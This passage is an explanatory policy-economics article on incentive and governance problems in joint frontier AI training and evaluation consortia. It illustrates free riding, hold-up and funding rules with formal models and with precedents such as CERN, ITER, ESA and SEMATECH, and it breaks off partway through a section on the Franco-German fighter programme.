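# Governance and incentive problems in joint frontier AI training and evaluation consortia

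## What a joint AI training or testing consortium is, and where partners' interests part

An AI consortium is a standing arrangement in which organisations or states pool resources for a shared AI project while remaining independent. In joint training, the partners combine money, computers, data or staff to build one AI model. In joint evaluation, they test AI models together, or test one another's models, under common methods or access terms. Both matter most for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, because very few organisations can build or examine one alone. The partners need each other for the work but want different things from it, and many of a consortium's rules exist to manage those differences.

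### What the work requires

Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of data, staff who can keep thousands of processors working on one job for months, and compute, or processing capacity, which is often measured in hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. The result is a file of model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a European Commission competition to build an open European model, required entrants to propose a model with at least 400 billion parameters. The winner gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing network, for one year, according to FCT, Portugal's public research funder. FCT's description of these conditions as comparable to those behind the world's most advanced models looks generous. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay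 on the OECD's AI policy site, put Europe's share of world compute at 5% in October 2025, against nearly three-quarters for US firms and 15% for China. On those figures, 2.5% of Europe's public machines is at most 0.125% of the world total.

Testing a model takes far less compute than training one. It requires access to the model, preferably before release, and people who know what to look for. Often one organisation has the model and another has the experts. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to give their models to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said that tests for national security risks depend on expertise that only such institutes and their governments have.

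### Why partners pool

The most obvious reason to train a model jointly is cost, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model and perhaps several billion within a few years. CFG, a Brussels think tank, says the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year. The OECD-hosted essay compares training to writing a book, and inference, the everyday running of a finished model, to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, while inference costs grow with the number of users. Countries can therefore split the training bill, then each take a copy of the model, run it independently and pay for their own inference.

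It is less clear whether pooling brings the frontier within reach. The essay argues that it does, for now. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more pessimistic about the middle powers, countries such as France, Japan or Canada that have money and expertise but trail the United States and China. Five American companies will probably put more than $700 billion into capital projects in 2026, and no coalition of middle powers could come close to that. This total isn't directly comparable with the price of a single training run, since most of a company's data centres do not spend the year training one model. But the price of a single run also leaves out failed experiments and salaries, so the essay's case is probably optimistic. Its count of talent has a similar weakness. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers "originate from or currently work" outside the two leading countries,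 so the count includes people who have left, such as a Canadian who moved to San Francisco ten years ago.

Fear of losing access to frontier models also gives countries a reason to pool resources. *Capability club*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), describes two routes to these models for a middle power. It can accept a special, dependent relationship with Washington or Beijing and risk coercion later, or it can build its own models, which is safer but too expensive for most national budgets. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that European Commission head Ursula von der Leyen raised the same worry in December 2026, saying that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year.

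Shared risk is mainly a reason to test models together. A model released by one country's company can do damage in every other country, including those that cannot examine it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

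### Four kinds of arrangement

- States train together. Seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative, a planned laboratory that would combine public compute with private investment, on 2 December 2026, as announced in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).
- Institutions train across borders. In Project Tapestry, sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging weights while each site's data stayed put, according to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*.
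- Rival companies test one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models.
- Government institutes test together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links institutes from nine countries and the EU, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

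Many projects mix these. EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, won the Grand Challenge and will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). A private firm leads the project, the public supplies the compute, and anyone may use the model. Noetra, a Japanese project for robotics models, has 44 investors but is part of a single country's industrial programme. Testing can also involve just two governments. Britain and Canada, for example, are exploring coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

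### What each partner is after

States want AI capability at home and influence over how others use it. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said the European initiative aims to make the next breakthroughs happen in Europe, and described membership as a seat in the talks about European AI, as quoted in Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. States also want prestige, though ministers seldom give it as a reason.

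Companies want profit, which can mean a cheaper model, public contracts or new customers for their chips. They also set terms. Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, points out that private investors pledged €150 billion to European AI in 2025 but made the pledge conditional on what Europe did in return. She also asks whether much of that money was coming anyway, which is worth asking of any partner that announces a large contribution.

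Universities want to publish, and they want access to the large computers that corporate laboratories use routinely but most academics never get to use. Research institutions with valuable data want to benefit from other institutions' data while keeping control of their own. Yann LeCun, the AI Alliance's chief science adviser, promoted federated training as a way to do this in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. Testing institutes want safety, for which they need early access to models, and some standing among their peers. The UK institute gained considerable standing from its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved able to exploit security weaknesses. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said afterwards that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security,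 minister says* (2026).

Some of these aims conflict, most obviously open publication and commercial return. If a consortium publishes its weights, a rival that paid nothing can immediately sell services built on them, but withholding the weights prevents outside researchers from checking or reusing the work. The founders of the European Future AI Initiative want both open science and start-ups, but their launch statement does not specify the licences, as noted in Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

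Concentrating compute also conflicts with partners' national interests. A large training run is easiest with many processors in one place, but then one country gets the building and the jobs while the others help pay for them. According to Brookings, EU member states are still competing over where compute will be located, whose national champion will lead, whose data the others may use and who will get the returns.

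In testing, partners' interests conflict over how much to disclose. A detailed account of how a model broke into computer systems would help other governments defend theirs, but it could also teach attackers. The developer may also expect it to frighten customers or help a rival. A government that bought or built the model for its own intelligence service has even less reason to share the details.

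### Seven partners and six problems

In a hypothetical consortium, seven partners, A to G, agree to train one frontier model that none of them would train alone. A is a large state with the biggest supercomputer. B, C and D are smaller states that pay mostly in cash. E is a company that supplies processors, F is a network of universities with researchers and data, and G is a public institute that tests models. A, E, F and G therefore make mostly in-kind contributions, meaning equipment, computer time, data or staff instead of cash. Each partner will receive a copy of the finished weights. The partners also have to agree on decision rights, the rules for who decides matters such as spending, model release and stopping a training run.

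Free riding means benefiting from a shared result while contributing less than one's share. D might pay half of what it promised, guessing that the other six will finish the model anyway and still give D a copy.

Hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner after the partner has made an investment that is worth little outside the project. Suppose F spends a year preparing its data for A's supercomputer, and A then demands a larger say over the model's release before it will let the run start. If F refuses, it loses the year's work.

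A contract could forbid that trick, but it couldn't forbid all of them. An incomplete contract is one that can't specify in advance what happens in every situation, so the parties have to bargain over some matters later. For example, the seven might sign a charter that promises open release but doesn't cover what happens if the model turns out to write working cyberattacks.

Two further problems arise because partners cannot see everything the others know or do. The first is hidden information, where one side knows something relevant before the deal that the other does not. For example, F may know that a third of its data is junk and sign anyway. The second is hidden action, where one side does something after the deal that the others cannot observe. For example, C might run its own jobs on processors it has reserved for the consortium.

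Last comes the participation constraint, the condition that a partner expects to do at least as well inside the consortium as outside it. Write $v_i$ for what partner $i$ expects to gain from the shared model, $c_i$ for its contribution and $o_i$ for its outside option, the net value of the best thing it could do instead. Partner $i$ joins only if

$$v_i - c_i \ge o_i.$$

The condition has to hold for each partner separately. A project can be very worthwhile for the seven as a group and still lose B. The condition also has to hold every time a partner can leave, so any change in $o_i$ is a problem for the other partners.

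The EU's AI gigafactories, very large data centres with part-public funding, may be a current example of both an incomplete contract and a failing participation constraint. Some companies that expected to benefit now doubt whether to take part, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Only €1 billion of a promised €5 billion in EU money is available so far, and the rest depends on a 2028 to 2034 budget that politicians have yet to agree. Fakti.bg reports the companies' doubts second-hand, from unnamed applicants who spoke to another outlet, so they are weak evidence of how many firms will withdraw. The funding gap is better supported, since EuroHPC, which runs the tender, limits its firm budget commitments to the first phase.

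### Why AI is unlike a particle accelerator

Advocates of joint training often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The OECD-hosted essay adds the aircraft maker Airbus and the fusion experiment ITER. These are fair precedents for sharing large costs but less useful as guides to keeping partners honest.

A partner can leave an AI consortium with a copy of the model, whereas a state that leaves CERN cannot take the accelerator. A model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary disk. Because the consortium still has its own copy, nobody may notice the copying for some time. Even an outsider without the weights can attempt distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one.

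AI models also age quickly, whereas physicists use an accelerator for decades. If development costs rise 3.5 times a year, as CFG says, a budget that covers a frontier model today will cover 29% of one next year and 8% the year after. An older model's value may fall more slowly, since it remains useful for many jobs, but slow negotiation still reduces what a fixed budget can buy. The Commission announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025 and opened the tender on 30 July 2026. At CFG's rate, the cost of a frontier model grew about sixfold in between.

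Military value also makes sharing harder. CERN's founding convention bars the laboratory from work for military requirements and commits it to publishing its results. An AI consortium could not easily promise either. The skill at finding security holes that the UK institute saw in Mythos is valuable to a bank that wants to fix its software, and at least as valuable to an intelligence service that wants to break into someone else's. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, expect national security agencies to push for tighter limits on distribution as such capabilities grow, at least if progress is fast and the best models are hard to copy.

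The outside option is also less stable for AI than for an accelerator. A country either has access to an accelerator or does not, but its alternatives to joining an AI consortium changed several times in 2026. Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, its more limited public version. According to Brookings, Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The US government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and later dropped both restrictions. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were offering near-frontier open-weight models, which anyone can download, at very low cost.

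An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters to partner D. D expects 100 from the consortium's model and contributes 60, for a net gain of 40. While D trusts its American supplier, bought access is worth 55 after fees, so D stays out. After a June like that one, D sees a one-half chance of losing access and has no substitute. The expected value of bought access falls to 27.5, so D joins. Then a free Chinese model worth 45 to D arrives, and D wants to leave.

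D's neighbours may not follow, because the same free model can be worth very different amounts to different partners. Brookings notes that regulators and security services may refuse a Chinese system in a power grid or a hospital at any price. A state that wants AI mainly for those uses therefore still has a strong reason to build. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They treat it and the speed of progress as the two things a middle power's strategy should depend on. Nobody knows how large the premium will be when a consortium formed today has a model to distribute.

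Joining a consortium can also change what a state can get outside it. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter stating that members of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain pact, could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It is unclear whether anyone sent the letter, and Brookings thinks its immediate target is a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a middle-power consortium. Even an independent project may rely heavily on American hardware, as Noetra's planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors shows. A state in D's position would have to weigh any loss of American chips or models against the benefits of joining.

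## Why partners put in too little, and how funding rules respond

A partner that joins a consortium still has to decide how much to put in. It bears the full cost of its contribution but shares the benefit with everyone else, so it has a reason to put in much less than would be best for the group. Partners can contribute too little even when all of them are honest and glad to have joined.

### How much effort goes missing

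*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) developed the standard model of this problem. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on that paper, describes the task as finding a way to pay team members who can observe the team's total output but not one another's effort. The theory fits data, staff and engineering time in an AI consortium fairly well, because the partners can all see how good the finished AI model is but may never know whether F sent its best data. It fits cash less well, because the partners can count cash. But states usually choose how much cash to offer, and the same arithmetic applies to that choice.

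Suppose each of the seven partners chooses an effort $e_i$, and the project's output is the sum of the seven efforts. Partner $i$'s effort costs $e_i^2/2$, so each extra unit costs more than the last. An extra unit adds 1 to output and has a marginal cost of $e_i$, so the group's surplus (output minus total cost) is largest when every partner supplies 1. Output is then 7, total cost is 3.5, and the surplus is 3.5.

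Now split the output equally. Partner $i$ keeps only a seventh of whatever it adds, so it chooses $e_i$ to maximise

$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7} e_j - \frac{e_i^2}{2},$$

which gives $e_i = 1/7$. Output falls from 7 to 1 and total cost to 1/14. The surplus is 13/14, about 27% of the 3.5 that the group could have had. With $n$ partners the fraction is $(2n-1)/n^2$, so two partners would keep 75% of the possible surplus and three would keep 56%.

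Giving each partner a full copy of the model's weights doesn't stop partners from putting in too little. Their incentive depends on how a partner's own gain from its effort compares with the whole group's gain, and with seven similar partners that ratio is one to seven whether they split revenue or copy a file. If an eighth partner joins and takes a copy, the first seven have no reason to work less. But their effort is now worth more to the group, so they fall further short of what would be best for the group.

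When stakes are unequal, the partner with the most to gain bears a disproportionate share of the cost. Suppose A expects half the total benefit and the other six expect a twelfth each. A then supplies 1/2 unit of effort and each of the others supplies 1/12. Total output is still 1, but A bears about 86% of the cost in return for half the benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser described a similar pattern in NATO in 1966.

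No rule that always distributes exactly what the team produces can solve this problem. For partner $i$ to supply the efficient effort, its reward has to rise by 1 whenever output rises by 1. For all seven partners to do so, total rewards would have to rise by 7, but there is only 1 more unit of output to distribute.

### Withholding the reward

Holmstrom's remedy is to pay the partners only if the team reaches a target, which here is the efficient output of 7. Each partner then gets 1, but if the team falls even slightly short, nobody gets anything. A partner that expects the other six to do their part nets 1/2 by working and nothing by slacking off, so it chooses to work. Someone outside the team has to run the scheme and keep the output after a miss. Holmstrom took this as a reason why firms whose owners and workers are partly separate people may do better than partnerships.

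Suppose the training run narrowly misses its target, with an output of 6.9. The contract requires the partners to lock away a working model, but all seven would be better off ignoring that clause, so they would renegotiate. Because each partner can foresee this, the threat doesn't deter anyone from putting in too little.

Giving the model to an outsider makes it harder for the partners to waive their own penalty, but the outsider then profits if they fail. The outsider could pay D 0.6 to do nothing, which is more than the 0.5 D nets by working, and collect the remaining output of about 6. Eswaran and Kotwal raised this objection in 1984.

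A run can also miss its target without anyone shirking, because processors failed or the engineers guessed wrong about the data. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that Holmstrom's remedy doesn't generally work for partners who dislike risk. Rasmusen's alternative, which he called a "massacre" contract, fines all but one randomly chosen partner after a failure and gives the fines to that partner. Risk-averse partners work hard to avoid this lottery. The contract secures full effort in more cases than any other rule that keeps the money inside the team, but finance ministers seem unlikely to sign it.

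Paying in stages is a milder and much more practical version. In the tender for the EU's AI gigafactories, a smaller project can receive up to €100 million of EU money in its first phase and up to €400 million more in its second, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. A larger project can receive twice those amounts. If the Commission ties the second phase to results, it will still hold four-fifths of its money when it judges them. The funder's threat is easier to believe than a threat by partners to lock away a finished model, because withholding a grant saves money, while locking away a model wastes something valuable. The threat weakens once a data centre is half-built and needs only a bit more money to be useful.

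### Projects with a minimum size

In Holmstrom's model, slightly less effort gives a slightly worse result. Some projects are closer to all or nothing. For example, a training run that stops halfway for lack of money may leave the partners with a model nobody wants.

Suppose the model costs 70, is useless if the partners raise any less, and is worth 15 to each of the seven. Building it gives the group a net gain of 35. If everyone pays 10, each partner nets 5, and a partner that withheld its 10 would stop the project and lose that 5. If nobody pays, a partner that alone paid 10 would lose it, and one that paid the whole 70 would get back only 15. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning that no partner can gain by changing its own choice alone.

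There are also lopsided equilibria. Five partners could each pay 14 and net 1, while the other two pay nothing and each net 15. The partners may therefore waste a lot of time trying to be one of the two that pay nothing.

Conditional pledges make the good outcome much more likely. Each partner promises 10, and nobody owes anything unless the promises reach 70. If the others promise too little, D keeps its money. If the other six have promised, D's own promise is worth 5 to it. As long as nobody is asked for more than 10, D has nothing to lose by promising. Similarly, CERN's founding convention took effect only once seven states had ratified it, including Switzerland, the host, and those states accounted for at least 75% of the planned contributions.

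Pledging takes time, though, and costs rise in the meantime. At the 3.5-fold yearly growth that CFG gives, a project that costs 70 today will cost 105 in about four months, which is all it is worth to the seven partners together. This calculation overstates the problem by holding the project's value at 105, since a better model would presumably be worth more. The partners could also settle for a model slightly behind the frontier.

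Conditional pledges also work only while each partner thinks its own money is decisive. Suppose D suspects that the others would find a replacement for its 10, and that they plan to release the model openly. D nets 5 by pledging. If it stays out, and the others finish the model with probability $r$, it expects $15r$. D therefore pledges only if

$$5 > 15r, \quad \text{or} \quad r < \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

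The consortium could refuse to give the model to anyone who hasn't paid, which would fully restore D's motive to pay. But public funders often want open release, and it may be the reason they joined. They can instead reserve extras for members, such as early access, training for their engineers or a say in what to build next. If D puts $r$ at 0.8, staying out is worth 12 to it, so the extras would need to be worth more than 7, which is nearly half the value of the model.

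### Research that leaks to rivals

Companies also have reason to hold back because their research can help their competitors. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, asked when two such companies would do more research if they chose the amount together.

In their model, two firms choose how much research to do and then compete in the same market. A unit of research by firm $i$ lowers its own unit cost by 1 and its rival's by $\beta$, which runs from 0 for perfect secrecy to 1 if everything leaks. After the firms have competed, firm $i$'s profit, before it pays for its research, is proportional to the square of

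$$M + (2-\beta)x_i + (2\beta-1)x_j.$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two firms' research, and $M$ is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the firms' initial unit cost. The last term is the effect of the rival's research on firm $i$. It is negative if $\beta$ is below one-half, because the research mostly makes the rival a tougher competitor. It is positive if $\beta$ is above one-half, because enough of the research leaks to firm $i$ to make it better off.

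Two firms that decide together take into account their effects on each other, which each would ignore if it decided alone. They therefore do more research than they would separately when leakage ($\beta$) is above one-half, and less when it is below. With $M = 18$, a demand slope of 1 and research costs of $x^2$, joint decisions raise research per firm from 3.2 units to 5.6 when leakage is high ($\beta = 0.8$), and cut it from 4.7 units to 2.9 when leakage is low ($\beta = 0.2$).

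Leakage varies a lot within AI. Published training methods and open weights leak almost entirely, while a private data set or a well-tuned cluster leaks very little. On this model, a joint budget makes sense for published work, but for work that rivals could keep secret, it may just be an agreement to compete less. The model also assumes that firms stick to the research levels they agree on, which Holmstrom's team members fail to do.

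SEMATECH, the American chip consortium, offers a partial test. Fourteen leading US semiconductor producers formed it in 1987 because they were worried about their shrinking market share, and the US government added $100 million a year. Members paid dues of about 1% of their chip sales, with a floor and a cap. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, used the accounts of US semiconductor firms to compare two hypotheses about what SEMATECH did for its members. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, SEMATECH obliged members to spend more on research that spills over to other firms, much as firms in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model do when $\beta$ is high. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, it saved members from each paying for the same research, so they would spend less.

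Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their overall research spending by about $300 million a year, three times the government subsidy. They concluded that the evidence favoured research sharing as the explanation. This gives no reason for a subsidy, since firms that save money by cooperating should be willing to pay for the cooperation themselves.

The US General Accounting Office judged in 1992 that SEMATECH showed how such a partnership could improve an industry's technological position, according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*. This doesn't really contradict Irwin and Klenow, because the chips could have improved while research budgets shrank. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a 2003 chapter from the US National Academies, more directly questions their estimated effect on spending, describing it as small and only marginally significant, so I would not put much weight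 on the exact $300 million.

Lower spending is also hard to interpret. A firm's research budget shrinks whether it stops duplicating its partners' experiments or leaves all the hard experiments to them. SEMATECH's later history points towards useful sharing. In 1994 its board decided to give up federal money after 1996, and the consortium carried on with its members' dues. Firms that had joined only for the subsidy would probably have left. It helped that SEMATECH concentrated on manufacturing equipment, which every member bought from the same suppliers, and stayed away from the members' own chip designs.

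### Income scales, shared components and contracts at home

CERN sets its member states' contributions by a formula based on net national income, averaged over recent years, and they pay mostly in cash. This removes most of the haggling over who pays what. A state that falls about two years behind on its payments loses its vote in the CERN Council.

A formula sets each state's share of the budget, but states can still disagree about the total. In 1996 Germany, short of money after reunification, pressed for a smaller CERN budget, and Britain supported it. CERN had to borrow and cut other spending to keep building the Large Hadron Collider. Basing shares on income also works badly if the benefits aren't proportional to income. If A had half the group's income, it would owe 35 of the model's cost of 70, and it would refuse because the model is worth only 15 to it.

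CERN publishes its results, so countries outside it can benefit for free. With the Large Hadron Collider, it found a good way to get them to contribute. In 1994 the Council approved a slow, two-stage construction plan, but left open a faster one if non-members helped fund it. Scientists in those countries wanted to use the machine, and funding from their countries could get it built sooner. The United States, Japan, India, Canada and Russia all contributed, and in 1996 the Council approved construction in a single stage.

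ITER, the fusion experiment in southern France, has seven partners. The EU covers about 45% of construction, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover about 9% each. Roughly 90% of this is contributed in kind, as components. Each partner earns an agreed credit for a component, whatever it costs to make. Governments like this arrangement because the money goes to domestic manufacturers, which learn to build parts of a fusion reactor. Each partner also bears its own cost overruns, which ought to discourage waste.

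ITER has still run well over budget and years behind schedule. In 2006 the partners expected to spend around €5 billion on construction and to start the machine in 2016. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed starting research operations in 2034 and experiments with the full fusion fuel in 2039. Estimates of the cost now exceed €20 billion, but nobody can check the total, because the partners don't all report what their components cost them. In 2018 a US Department of Energy official told Congress that the figure would be $65 billion. ITER's managers disagreed and put it at about a third of that.

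Some of this would have happened under any funding rule, since nobody had built such a machine before. But contributions in kind caused further delays. The reactor's central steel chamber has nine sectors, five from Europe and four from South Korea, which must fit together precisely. When engineers found that the edges of some sectors were the wrong shape, assembly had to wait for repairs. A central buyer with cash could have chosen one supplier for all nine, or changed suppliers more easily.

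Processor time is easier to combine than steel, but an hour on one machine can provide much more computing than an hour on another. Finland's LUMI supercomputer uses AMD processors, Italy's Leonardo uses Nvidia chips of the A100 generation, and Germany's JUPITER uses much newer Nvidia chips. An H100, one generation newer than the A100, can do about three times as much training arithmetic per hour as an A100. If a consortium credits every GPU-hour equally, each partner has a reason to offer time on its oldest machine. The partners would need an exchange rate, perhaps based on how quickly each machine trains a standard test model.

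The European Space Agency (ESA) collects cash and tries to spend it in the countries that paid. Its convention defines a return coefficient, which is a country's share of the weighted value of ESA contracts divided by its share of contributions, and sets the ideal at 1. Member states must fund the science programme according to their income, but they choose how much to give to optional programmes such as launchers. That freedom would invite free riding without the return rule, which lets a minister tell voters that much of the money will come back as contracts for domestic firms. In November 2025 ESA's members committed a record €22.1 billion.

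The rule raises costs, because the cheapest or best supplier may be in the wrong country, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose every 10 that D pays brings it jobs and skills worth 3, so its real cost is 7. If spreading the contracts around makes the project 10% more expensive, D's bill rises to 11 and its real cost to 7.7, still well below the 10 it would pay without the rule. With these invented numbers, D comes out ahead unless the rule adds more than about 43% to the project's cost.

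Mario Draghi argued in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that ESA's geographic-return rule fragments the industry and duplicates capacity, and he recommended phasing it out. The objection is probably stronger for AI training. Satellites have many parts that different countries can make, whereas a consortium that split its processor spending by country could end up with seven medium-sized clusters, none big enough for a large training run.

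### What the European Future AI Initiative has raised

The European Future AI Initiative takes several kinds of contribution and has so far published no formula for any of them. Its seven founding states are France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg, and the Commission supports it. The Élysée values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews. Private partners account for €800 million of this over five years, in a mix of money, computing time and engineering help. They include the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. Super Express attributes more than €800 million to those two companies alone.

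The launch statement does not break down the €800 million by company or give the cash amount the laboratory will receive. This matters because a laboratory can't pay researchers with AMD's engineering support, and a company can value its own processors and staff time generously.

The seven states are studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. They have not said how they would divide the hours among themselves or which machines would supply them, so a state that expects the others to cover the total can still offer very little. However, the plan separates providers from users by having the states pool their computing time in a consortium that will own a non-profit laboratory. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and allocate the time. Its threat to move processors from a weak project to a better one is more believable than a threat from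 partners who must vote to punish one another.

Spread evenly over the 8,760 hours in a year, the public contribution comes to

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{8{,}760} \approx 11{,}400$$

The seven states are considering the equivalent of less than half of the German machine JUPITER, which has about 24,000 GPUs, running without a break. Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro pentru șapte* reports that the smallest planned gigafactories would have at least 25,000 AI chips each and the largest up to 100,000. Private companies passed that size some time ago. xAI opened its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia processors and doubled it within months, and newer clusters are larger.

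The hours would still support serious research. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100 hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024. At 100 million hours a year, the laboratory could complete three such runs annually on similar chips, or about one on A100s. Either way, it would need thousands of those processors in one place at once, which the states have not yet promised.

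The total of more than €1 billion is also difficult to reconcile with its parts. Without the private €800 million, a little over €200 million may remain. Five years of public computing would be 500 million GPU-hours, so even if the whole remainder went to computing, it would come to about 40 cents per GPU-hour. Renting a recent Nvidia processor commercially costs about $2 an hour or more. The Élysée may have counted only part of the computing time, since the states are still studying it, or the first phase may be shorter than five years.

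The December launch came later than the founders planned. Bertuzzi's *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (2026) reported in January that France, Germany and the Commission meant to launch a version of the project in late March 2026. In May, with no joint laboratory yet, Germany launched its own €125 million programme to create frontier AI laboratories in Europe. Jano Costard of SPRIND, the German innovation agency that runs the programme, said that global competition was moving too fast to wait for others, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). The programme may well produce researchers and ideas that the joint laboratory can use, and it also gives Germany a fallback if its partners pay too little. The joint laboratory's organisers expect to announce more contributors when operations begin in the second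 quarter of 2027.

### The price of a joint frontier project

Published cost estimates for a joint frontier project are far higher than €1 billion. The blueprint *Building CERN for AI* (2025) estimated that a European project would cost about €35 billion over three years. Higher estimates reach about $500 billion over four years, the amount and period that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 for Stargate, their American data-centre programme. The estimates differ so much largely because they make different assumptions about how much computing the project must own and how closely it must keep up with the leading companies.

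If the initiative's announced €1 billion covers five years, the European estimate is nearly 60 times as much per year. The initiative could still succeed, because its founders want to work on models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science, and testing a good idea in any of these may need only a modest cluster. The minimum size matters much more if they later decide to build a general model that competes with the best American ones.

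Europe is already trying to raise money on roughly the scale of the €35 billion estimate, but for computing sites that will serve many companies and researchers. The gigafactory programme combines up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion that the Commission hopes to attract from private investors. Eighteen member states have agreed to join EuroHPC in buying computing time from the sites, according to The Brussels Times. A joint training project would have to compete with the sites' other users for time.

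The choice of funding rule would make a large difference to what each of the initiative's seven states pays towards a total of €35 billion. An equal split would be €5 billion each, more than 5% of Luxembourg's annual output. On a CERN-style scale, using 2024 GDP as a rough stand-in for national income, Luxembourg would pay about €250 million over the three years and Germany about €13 billion. Germany would then have good reason to ask for the data centre, the contracts or a larger vote in return.

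## Hold-up, exit and control of shared computers and model weights

If Germany paid the largest share and got the data centre in return, the other six states would need its cooperation for every training run. That would affect what they invest before the first run, because money spent adapting to one machine is hard to recover elsewhere.

### An investment that only works in one place

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explained hold-up with the example of a printing press. A printer installs a press for a publisher that has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs the printer $4,000 a day and running it costs another $1,500, so the printer just breaks even. The next-best publisher would pay only $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can cut its payment by almost $2,000 a day and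 the printer will still be better off accepting than switching, so a printer that expects such a cut won't buy the press.

In the seven-partner consortium, the universities (F) can spend 10 on cleaning their data and rewriting their software for the big state's (A's) cluster. This adds 16 to the partners' joint value, a net gain of 6. The work is useless on other machines, and no contract can describe it precisely enough to fix a price in advance, so F and A bargain over the 16 after F has spent the 10. If they split it equally, F gets 8 and loses 2. F expects this and doesn't do the work, even if A has never threatened anyone.

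A could offer to pay half the cost, so that each would pay 5 and get 8. This works well for spending that shows up on invoices, such as storage or software licences, but badly for the attention of F's best engineers, since F could take the 5 and assign its weakest staff.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, looked at who controls the asset. They defined ownership as the right to decide every use of an asset that the contract doesn't cover. An owner can go on using the asset if talks fail, so it bargains from a better position. Let $d$ be what F's work would be worth to F without A's agreement. F then gets $d$ plus half of what remains:

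$$d + \frac{16-d}{2} = 8 + \frac{d}{2}.$$

F invests if $d$ is above 4. If F controlled the cluster and could get 12 from its work alone, it would expect 14 and invest.

Moving control of the cluster from A to F weakens A's incentive to invest. Suppose A can spend 10 on rebuilding the cluster's network, which also adds 16. A would do the work if it had control, because it would expect to receive 14, but without control it would expect only 8 and would not. With these numbers, moving control to F gains F's investment but loses A's. The move helps only if A would invest anyway. If the network work added 24, A would expect 12 even without control, so the partners should give control to F and get both investments.

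Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to many people and many assets. They found that assets that are useless apart should have the same owner, so a cluster and its power supply should probably have the same owner too. They also found that at most one party should have a veto over any asset, because each extra veto lets one more partner demand a share of someone else's gain. Joint projects tend to give several partners a veto, since partners who don't trust one another all want one.

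The evidence for hold-up is disputed. The best-known real case that Klein and his co-authors used was Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors and supposedly exploited GM's dependence on it in the 1920s. Ronald Coase re-examined the records and argued in 2000 that no such hold-up took place. The theory also wrongly assumes that bargaining always ends in a deal.

### The Franco-German fighter

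France and Germany launched a joint fighter programme, the Future Combat Air System, in 2017. Two years later, France's Dassault Aviation and the European group Airbus agreed that Dassault would lead on the aircraft and Airbus on the drones and the "combat cloud" linking everything. Spain then joined, and Airbus represented two of the three countries, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*.

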